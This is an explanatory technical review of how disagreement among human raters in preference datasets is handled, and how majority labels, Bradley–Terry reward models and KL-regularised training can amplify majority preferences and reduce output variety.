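These probabilities are less certain than they look. Jha checked them by resampling the real comparisons, which also displaced a model 28% of the time. But the real gaps are uneven, and Jha estimates that the 0.8-point gap alone had a 38% chance of producing a swap. Putting all five real gaps into the same statistical model gives about 60%, so the match at 28% seems to be a coincidence. The general conclusion that closer models are easier to reorder still holds, though a swap between two nearly equal models may not matter much.

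Averaging doesn't help anyone who uses the labels one at a time. Jha had three open-weight language models judge a sample of MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Whether an automated judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Jha first blamed noise in the labels, then withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judges showed the smallest effect. Jha expects the same problem in reward models, which also learn from single labels, but did not test this.

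### Causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs to find out why raters disagreed. They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. These shares depend on how many raters judge each pair, because one dissenter is enough to make a pair contested. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

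They then sorted 50 contested pairs from each dataset by cause, allowing several causes per pair. The most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Factual errors or garbled output | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
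| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |

For example, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one model introduced itself as a database while the other displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request. Part of the difference between the datasets comes from their prompts, since some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection of harmful requests.

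Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of them. The examples make this plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). Most pairs of answers differ in length and format, including pairs on which all raters agree. To show that length causes disagreement, the researchers would need to find larger length differences in contested pairs than in uncontested ones.

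*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, names task design as another possible cause of disagreement. HelpSteer3 probably contains an example. Raters from one contractor mostly called an answer "better", while those from another, who judged the non-English pairs, leaned towards "slightly better" or split evenly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

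Professional training does not remove differences in taste. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 professional creatives judged AI-made advertisements, brand images, videos, web pages and desktop applications. They agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on whether it looked good. One reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

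Agreement also changed as the work progressed. Hopkins and colleagues report Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly several people rank the same items, which can be converted to the average rank correlation between pairs of their five evaluators. For advertising images, the correlation rose from 0.18 at the brainstorming stage to 0.44 for final edits, where people could point to flaws such as unreadable text. For web landing pages, it fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the fall to taste, because by then every model produced acceptable pages. But the pages' average scores had also converged to between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, which by itself lowers agreement.

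### Whether raters have a stable preference

An explanation by taste assumes that each rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Much work on disagreement asks how to combine people's preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should first find out which responses are preferences at all, and they distinguish four kinds:

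- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to give an answer. Developers should drop it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It holds some information, but a better-designed question would yield more.
- A measurement artefact comes from a misread or confusing task, so the remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
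- A genuine preference survives repetition and rewording, and is suitable for training.

Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases where one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 57% of a set of 44 conflicting ratings as non-attitudes. This figure covers only the conflicts they selected, not all ratings, and it depends on their judgment of which content gives people something to have an opinion about.

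In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency. The scale may explain some of this pattern, however, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

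These are scores for single items, and choosing between two answers may be easier. In the most direct test of such choices, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". People agreed with themselves about as often as raters in other datasets agree with each other. If that held for the same people and the same pairs, most disagreement would be day-to-day error rather than lasting differences in taste. But these comparisons concerned how an assistant uses what it remembers about a user, and with only 75 of them, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

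Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests: repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the answers, and asking several questions about the same value. Developers could limit the cost by repeating only a small subset of items. None of these tests would reveal that one person consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Finding that out requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond.

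Ghafouri and colleagues accept that unstable choices can still be informative when preferences are constructed. Someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a model can learn that. But they worry that the same 75% could come from a habit of choosing the first answer shown, which a model should not learn, and a single rating is not enough to distinguish the two. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

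### Dropping contested pairs

Developers more often filter by agreement between raters, or between raters and models. Wang and colleagues say they did so for HelpSteer2 because noisy labels can confuse a model about what earns a high score. They set a two-point limit on the spread between ratings to reduce noise without discarding too much data, and recognised that some of the spread reflected real differences in preference.

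*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for filtering. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set under a strict protocol, and language models used those pairs as examples to label similar ones. A reward model trained on the results then screened the remaining pairs. A pair could stay if the model scored the originally preferred answer higher, and language models decided the other cases. The researchers also checked labels against a second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified.

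In tests on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding filtered pairs kept raising its scores. Much of the gain seems to come from careful checking. The average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when people curated pairs by looking only at the conversation and the two answers, and to 74.2 when they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools.

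Many of the discarded pairs also seem to have been mislabelled rather than contested. Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them back, which raised their best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. If people had been evenly divided over those pairs, reversing the labels should have made little difference. But the benchmarks mostly test whether a model prefers a designated answer, so they would not measure any loss on questions where people reasonably differ. A reward model that screens its own future training data may also keep the pairs that match its existing biases.

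Filtering can even make a contested pair unanimous. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and five raters judge the pair under Nvidia's rules for HelpSteer3. At least three raters must prefer the same answer, and their verdicts always lie within two points of each other. If the rule keeps three of those verdicts, the pair enters the dataset as unanimous, and 32% of the time the unanimous choice is B, which most people like less.

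Dropping contested pairs also removes some kinds of examples more than others. If Zhang and colleagues are right about why raters disagree, many of the lost examples are about length, ambiguous requests and when to refuse. The finished model still has to decide how long an answer should be and when to refuse, but its training data contains less evidence that people differ on these points.

When a dataset is published with only combined labels, other researchers cannot recover individual raters' choices from it, including those of a minority. Jha could not use HelpSteer2 because its standard release has averaged scores and no rater identities, and Zhang and colleagues needed its creators' help to publish the individual verdicts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from five countries that instead has several people respond to the same prompts and keeps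 their written reasons. Developers who want a single label can still average such data.

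## What a reward model learns from split preferences

Whichever pairs a developer keeps, the reward model has to turn raters' choices into one score per answer. Developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between them:

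$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share $p$ of raters prefer A and the gap is $d$, the loss for that pair and its slope are

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d)) \qquad\qquad L'(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

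The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a rater prefers A equals $p$, the share of raters who do. This happens when the reward gap between A and B is $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.405.

A majority label replaces the 0.6 with 1. The slope is then negative at every $d$, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.405, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Training therefore keeps increasing the gap unless something limits it, such as a penalty on large scores or early stopping.

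Other pairs also limit the gap, because a reward model has to score similar answers in similar ways. Suppose thousands of pairs offer the same choice between a direct answer and a cautious one, and people always split 60/40 in favour of the direct one. If one rater labels each pair, about 60% of the labels favour directness and the model learns a gap of 0.405, although no single label records a split. If three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority label, 64.8% of the labels favour directness and the gap grows to 0.61. With 101 raters per pair, 98% of the labels favour directness and the gap is 3.9. Paying for more raters and then keeping only the majority label therefore widens the gap. A soft label, which records how the raters split, gives a gap of 0.405 on average with any number of raters.

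Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that even with soft labels, the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores. A gap near zero may mean that everyone finds the answers equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer each. The next section covers reward models that output a distribution and can in principle separate these cases.

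Bradley–Terry models do well on benchmarks despite this limitation. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2 with only the Bradley–Terry loss, and in 2025 their best model beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. They also compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter base model, and the versions with modified losses had lower average scores than the plain one. But as noted earlier, these benchmarks barely cover questions on which people are split.

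### From a small gap to a near-certain answer

The developer next trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the standard objective,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

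Here $\pi$ gives the trained model's probabilities, $\pi_{ref}$ gives the starting model's, $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the odds of A over B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

For a gap of 0.405, the multiplier is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model gives A and B equal odds and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model keeps the 60/40 split. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The table shows how often the trained model gives A when it gives one of the two:

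| $\beta$ | Soft labels, equal starting odds | Majority of three raters, equal starting odds | Soft labels, A starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 65% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 93.5% |

With no penalty at all, as Xiao and colleagues note, even a 51/49 split would make the model always give A.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the split exactly and that training reaches the optimum, but real training usually stops sooner. $\beta$ also means little by itself, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shortcut that trains directly on pairs, aims at the same optimum.

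A model is rarely equally likely to give either of two particular answers before training on preferences. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small models, one answer was often far more probable than the other, perhaps because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. If the starting model almost never gives an answer, the trained model will almost never give it either, however many raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse". Comparing exact wordings probably overstates the problem, though. A model may recommend tea as often as coffee, even if one particular sentence about tea is a thousand times as probable as one about coffee.

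They also tested an objective that rewards variety instead of closeness to the starting model. Its optimum is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so it reproduces the raters' split from any starting point. At first, this objective made the smaller model produce unreadable text, because nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense and each kept some probability. After they limited the reward for variety to text that was plausible under the starting model, the trained models' choices came 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's than under the standard objective. So a developer can avoid much of the amplification without collecting new labels.

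Whether developers should avoid amplifying the majority preference depends on the task. If 60% of users prefer A and the model cannot tell which users they are, always giving A pleases 60% of them. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%. Amplification is plainly harmful when the purpose is variety, as in brainstorming or simulating a survey. It also disappoints the same 40% every time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% wanting nuanced caveats, and argues that such losses add up. If users split 60/40 on three unrelated matters of style, a model that always follows the majority suits only 22% of them on all three.

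### When the majority's favourite loses

With three or more answers, a single set of scores may not fit all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if a developer pools comparisons from raters with different preferences, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of voters who prefer them to each rival.

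Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column is:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins with 1.4 against 1.2, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. The reason follows from the slope of the loss. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each answer add up to the wins it actually had:

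$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

An answer with more wins therefore needs a higher score. Solving these equations for the example gives B a score 0.31 higher than A's and C a score 1.24 lower than A's. The model then predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% actually do. More data would not correct this, because the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons.

The theorem also assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, so the theorem predicts the effect of pooling only approximately. The result also depends on which pairs raters compare. If nobody had compared C with anything, A would have won by 0.405. Majority labels also make A the winner, since a majority prefers it to each of the other two answers. Switching from majority labels to soft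 labels may therefore change which answer wins, as well as the margin.

B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. The better choice depends on how much people care, which comparisons do not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices would remove this information, even though it matters far more to the students who need it than it bothers the rest. They prove that no method using only comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit. They also show that the Bradley–Terry ranking generally matches average benefit when the differences between raters behave like the same kind of random error for every answer. Pooling raters' comparisons is therefore fairly safe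 when they disagree because of carelessness, but risky when they disagree because their needs differ.

Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely reported the order A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of pooling using Anthropic data in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Almost any way of averaging the two goals would produce a rate between the other two, so the experiment shows a drawback of pooling but does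 not test the Borda result in particular.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the losing answer was acceptable. Adding the same number to every Bradley–Terry score doesn't change the predictions, so no particular score marks where an answer becomes good enough. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysians judge answers separately instead of comparing them. Three people marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. For instance, an answer can reasonably date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

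The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily people accepted answers. They accepted 65% of answers overall, and if they had made each decision independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer that a majority approved. The figure is therefore weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, but it does show that choosing a single winner often leaves out another answer that most raters would have accepted.

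### Taste and shared bias in the same score

Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. They may disagree, with 60% of them always wanting more detail and the rest always wanting less. Or they may share a bias, with length swaying every rater slightly, so that each picks the longer answer 60% of the time. The pooled labels are the same in both cases, and so is the reward gap of 0.405. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives the longer answer 58 times as often as the shorter one.

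Soft labels, or a separate score for each rater, would preserve the preference of the 40% who want short answers, but they would not correct a shared bias, because every rater's labels contain it. To distinguish a split in preferences from a shared bias, a developer needs many labels from each rater and a record of who gave them.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Verbalized Sampling* that reward models favour some answers for their length and style. Better data seem to reduce the problem. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect differences in content despite differences in style. An earlier 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork team scored 64.7 on it, while a model of the same size trained on the data that Liu and colleagues curated scored 82.6, still with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The two have different base models, and judging content better would also raise the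 score, so less reliance on style may explain only part of the gain.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied a subtler bias, towards text that sounds familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and can process easily. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset. They then used pretrained models to calculate how probable each answer was, per word or word fragment. If one answer was more probable by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 or 1.47 times as high, depending on the pretrained model. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

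Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing is often predictable, and raters may have good reason to find it more helpful. The regressions controlled for correctness but not for clarity or length, so they probably overstate the bias toward predictable text. The bias is also not purely human, since GPT-4 labeled one of the four datasets.

Even a modest preference for typical text could have a large effect after training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus $\alpha \log \pi_{ref}(y)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

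$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{true}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, training raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, and odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. The HelpSteer estimates of $\alpha$, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula because they are based on the average probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The odds ratios are easier to apply. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the bias is as strong as estimated, training multiplies the odds of an answer that is one standard deviation more typical by $1.42^{10}$ to $1.47^{10}$, or about 33 to 47.

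This narrowing can happen even when raters agree. If they all had the same slight preference for familiar jokes, a chatbot trained with a reward model that had learned this preference perfectly would still repeat a few of them.

### Loss of variety after training

Trained models repeat themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, and each time it replied that the car got a flat tyre because it "ran over a fork in the road". More recently, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice between options, models gave the same one more than 94% of the time.

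Preference training causes only part of this loss of variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured, at several stages of training, how much the meaning of poems varied when Tulu 3 models continued the same text repeatedly. The score fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after training on sample answers, then to 10.8% after DPO, which uses preference data.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made a broader comparison with Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's variety:

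| Version of Olmo 3 | Sample answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons at length | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Training on the sample answers again reduced variety the most, especially for the reasoning version, whose samples came from only two other models. That version had little variety left before it was trained on the preference pairs. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety.

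Disagreement between people cannot explain the loss of variety from these preference pairs, because no person compared the answers in them (see the first section). The direct version still lost almost a quarter of the original variety at this stage. To isolate the effect of split votes, researchers could train the same model twice on the same pairs, once with soft labels and once with majority labels, and compare the variety of the answers.

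Training removes many wrong answers, and losing the variety among them does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among correct answers alone. Only 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Stories also became less varied, which someone reading a hundred of them would notice, but a language model acting as judge preferred them to the pretrained model's stories more than 97% of the time.

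The narrowing does not always happen. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match, and divided it by the same figure for people. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. In the 60/40 example, two people match 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and a model with odds of 58 to 1 matches itself 97% of the time, a ratio of 1.9. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further training on people's own answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

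The trained model can also still produce much of the missing variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems at once, each with its probability, the variety score after DPO was about 30% instead of 10.8%. A user who asks for one answer will still get the most typical one. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore variety by themselves, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, not asking for several answers.

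## Methods that model disagreement and how they compare with averaging

A developer who wants to preserve a split among raters has to keep more than the majority label, but few published papers describe doing so. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had a language model extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. The 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025 settled disagreements as follows:

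| Method | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| None described | 75.6% |
| Majority vote | 12.0% |
| Discussion until the annotators agree | 5.5% |
| Other or mixed | 2.6% |
| An expert decides | 2.2% |
| A third annotator decides | 1.4% |
| Soft labels | 0.6% |
| Votes weighted by reliability or expertise | 0.1% |

The "none described" category includes tasks with a single annotator and tasks where researchers averaged the scores, so it does not show that three quarters of researchers ignored disagreement. Among the 464 tasks with a described method, 49% used a majority vote and 2.4% kept soft labels. The soft-label figure comes from 11 tasks, and the language model's classifications for this category matched people's final verdict 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. The true share could easily be two or three times as high, but it would still be small. More than half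 of the tasks evaluated a model's output, so the table describes general research habits more than training data.

### Estimating each rater's error rate

The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, uses the record of who gave each label but assumes that every item has one true label. It needs raters who have each judged many items. Starting from the vote shares as a first guess at the true labels, it repeats two steps until the results stop changing:

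1. Estimate how often each rater gives each label when the true label is $k$, and how common each true label is.
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.

In the second step, the probability that item $i$ has true label $k$ is

$$P(z_i = k) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi_j(x_{ij} \mid k)$$

where $p_k$ is how common label $k$ is, $x_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave, and $\pi_j$ is that rater's estimated rate of giving it when the truth is $k$. The output is a probability for each possible label and a table of error rates for each rater.

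Weighting raters by their accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose two raters who are right 70% of the time want to keep a page, and one who is right 95% of the time wants to discard it. If keeping and discarding are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of keeping are $(0.7/0.3)^2 \times (0.05/0.95)$, or 0.29 to 1, so the method discards the page with 78% confidence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, describes such reweighting as a standard variant of majority voting. However, it was very rare in the papers that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined.

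The assumption of one true label is a problem when raters differ in taste. Suppose five raters compare direct answers with cautious ones, shown in random order. Three always choose the direct answer and two always choose the cautious one. The method starts by giving the direct answer a 60% chance of being the true winner. One round raises this to 88%, and a second raises it above 99.99%, so the method treats the two raters who chose cautious answers as wrong every time.

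This can also affect questions that have a right answer. If half of the pairs were matters of taste and half were factual questions that all five raters answered correctly, the method would rate the two cautious raters as 50% accurate and give their votes no weight, even on the factual questions. Shared bias causes the opposite error, because raters who all make the same mistake look highly accurate. Dawid–Skene therefore suits labels that someone could in principle check, from raters whose mistakes are mostly independent.

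### Keeping the split

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each label, but not who chose which. Training requires labels from several raters for at least some items. It minimises cross-entropy, the same loss used for reward models but with any number of possible labels, so the model learns to predict these shares.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts keep disreeing, their vote shares estimate the probability of each label far better than any single vote. This is right on average, but a few votes give a very rough estimate for any one item. Three raters split on 14% of items where 95% of people agree, and are unanimous on 28% of items where people divide 60/40. Training on the vote shares of three raters (a soft label) is useful mainly because the model can pool many similar items.

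Models trained on soft labels predict how annotators split better than models trained on majority labels. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), their average KL divergence from the annotators' distribution was 0.356, compared with 0.575 for majority-label models (0 is a perfect match). The result held over ten training runs, but it is unsurprising, since soft labels train a model to match that distribution and the test measures how well it does so.

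Evidence of other benefits is weaker. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studied enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a step unstated. A soft-label model found 70.6% of the implicit ones, compared with 60.8% for a majority-label model. Annotators disagreed most about these cases, and a majority vote tended to label them as containing no enthymeme. But the two models also had different training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping disagreement, as the paper acknowledges. A model can also find more implicit arguments by applying the label more often.

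*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that training on soft labels changed which comments the model got right more than it changed the number it got right. The soft-label models were also poor at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones, with a ROC-AUC only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-count model. A developer who wants to send contested items to a person may need a separate model trained to predict disagreement.

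### Predicting each rater's label

Predicting each rater's labels requires training data that records who gave each label. Later work describes a design that Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed in 2022, in which one neural network processes the text and passes the result to a separate small classifier, or head, for each rater. Each head learns only from its own rater's labels, while the shared network learns from everyone's. The model outputs one predicted label per rater, and a developer can keep these separate or combine them.

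A model can predict how raters split without predicting which raters are on which side. If half of the raters always say "sexist" and the other half never do, a constant prediction of 50/50 matches every split but doesn't help predict any one rater's label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research competition that scores the two abilities separately. One team of entrants, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), showed a language model examples of a rater's past labels and asked it to predict new ones. They report that this worked, and that pooling the predictions for individual raters gave competitive soft labels. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, however, asking language models to imitate individual raters, or to predict the vote count, did not consistently match the raters better than asking for a single verdict.

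The main weakness of separate heads is the amount of data they need. A head trained on 50 labels can easily fit an annotator's mistakes as if they were opinions, and the model has no head for an annotator who was not in the training data.

### Minority judgements in a hate-speech dataset

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares these methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and disagreed on about half. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained one on majority labels and another on soft labels. The third had a head for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and the researchers averaged the heads' probabilities to get a single prediction.

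| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on split posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Predictions on split posts that match a dissenting annotator | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a post split between "hate" and "offensive" | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

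Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can recover what a majority vote discards, and that researchers have to address the problem earlier, when they design the labels and recruit the annotators. They suggest a graded scale of harm instead of separate categories for "hate" and "offensive".

The experiment does not establish this, because the accuracy figures use the majority label as the right answer. When three annotators split two to one on a post, only two of them match the majority label, so their average accuracy is two thirds by definition. A fourth annotator would probably match it less often, since a different panel might have had a different majority. Accuracy of 58% on these posts may therefore be close to what another person would achieve. It would be fairer to test soft labels by comparing the predicted split with the actual one, and to test the heads by comparing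 each one's predictions with its own annotator's labels. The researchers acknowledge that averaging the heads discards the individual predictions that the heads were built to keep.

The confidence figures are more useful. When the majority-label model was wrong about posts that had split the annotators, its confidence was 71%, which supports the complaint that majority labels make contested judgements look settled. However, a model that was less confident about everything would show the same improvement, so the figures would be more informative alongside confidence on the posts classified correctly.

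It is also uncertain how much of the disagreement reflects values. Of the split posts in the test set, 42.6% were split only between "hate" and "offensive", which the researchers take as a sign that annotators draw the line in different places. But in the other 57%, at least one annotator chose "normal". Posts with the majority label "offensive" split most often, possibly because that category lies between the other two and annotators can err in either direction.

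Their best evidence against carelessness comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. When two annotators chose different labels for a post split between "hate" and "offensive", their highlights overlapped as much as those of pairs who chose the same label (0.586 against 0.568, where 1 means identical words). They evidently read the same words and judged them differently. But someone who wavers between the two labels from day to day might also highlight the same slur each time. The researchers accept that they cannot distinguish lasting differences between annotators from noise, because they had only three annotators per post and no information about those annotators. They also tested only one dataset and one type of model.

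### Choosing whose judgement counts

Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning in 2022. As Muhumuza and colleagues describe it, the system models every annotator, and the developer decides how much weight each demographic group gets in its decisions. It takes the annotators' labels and backgrounds as input and outputs the verdict of a simulated jury.

Suppose that 30% of one group and 80% of another would remove a certain comment. If the first group makes up 90% of the annotators, only 35% of the whole pool would remove it, so a majority vote would keep it. A jury drawn equally from both groups would vote 55% for removal. Both results depend on how the groups are weighted, and in an ordinary majority vote the weights depend on who happened to sign up for the work.

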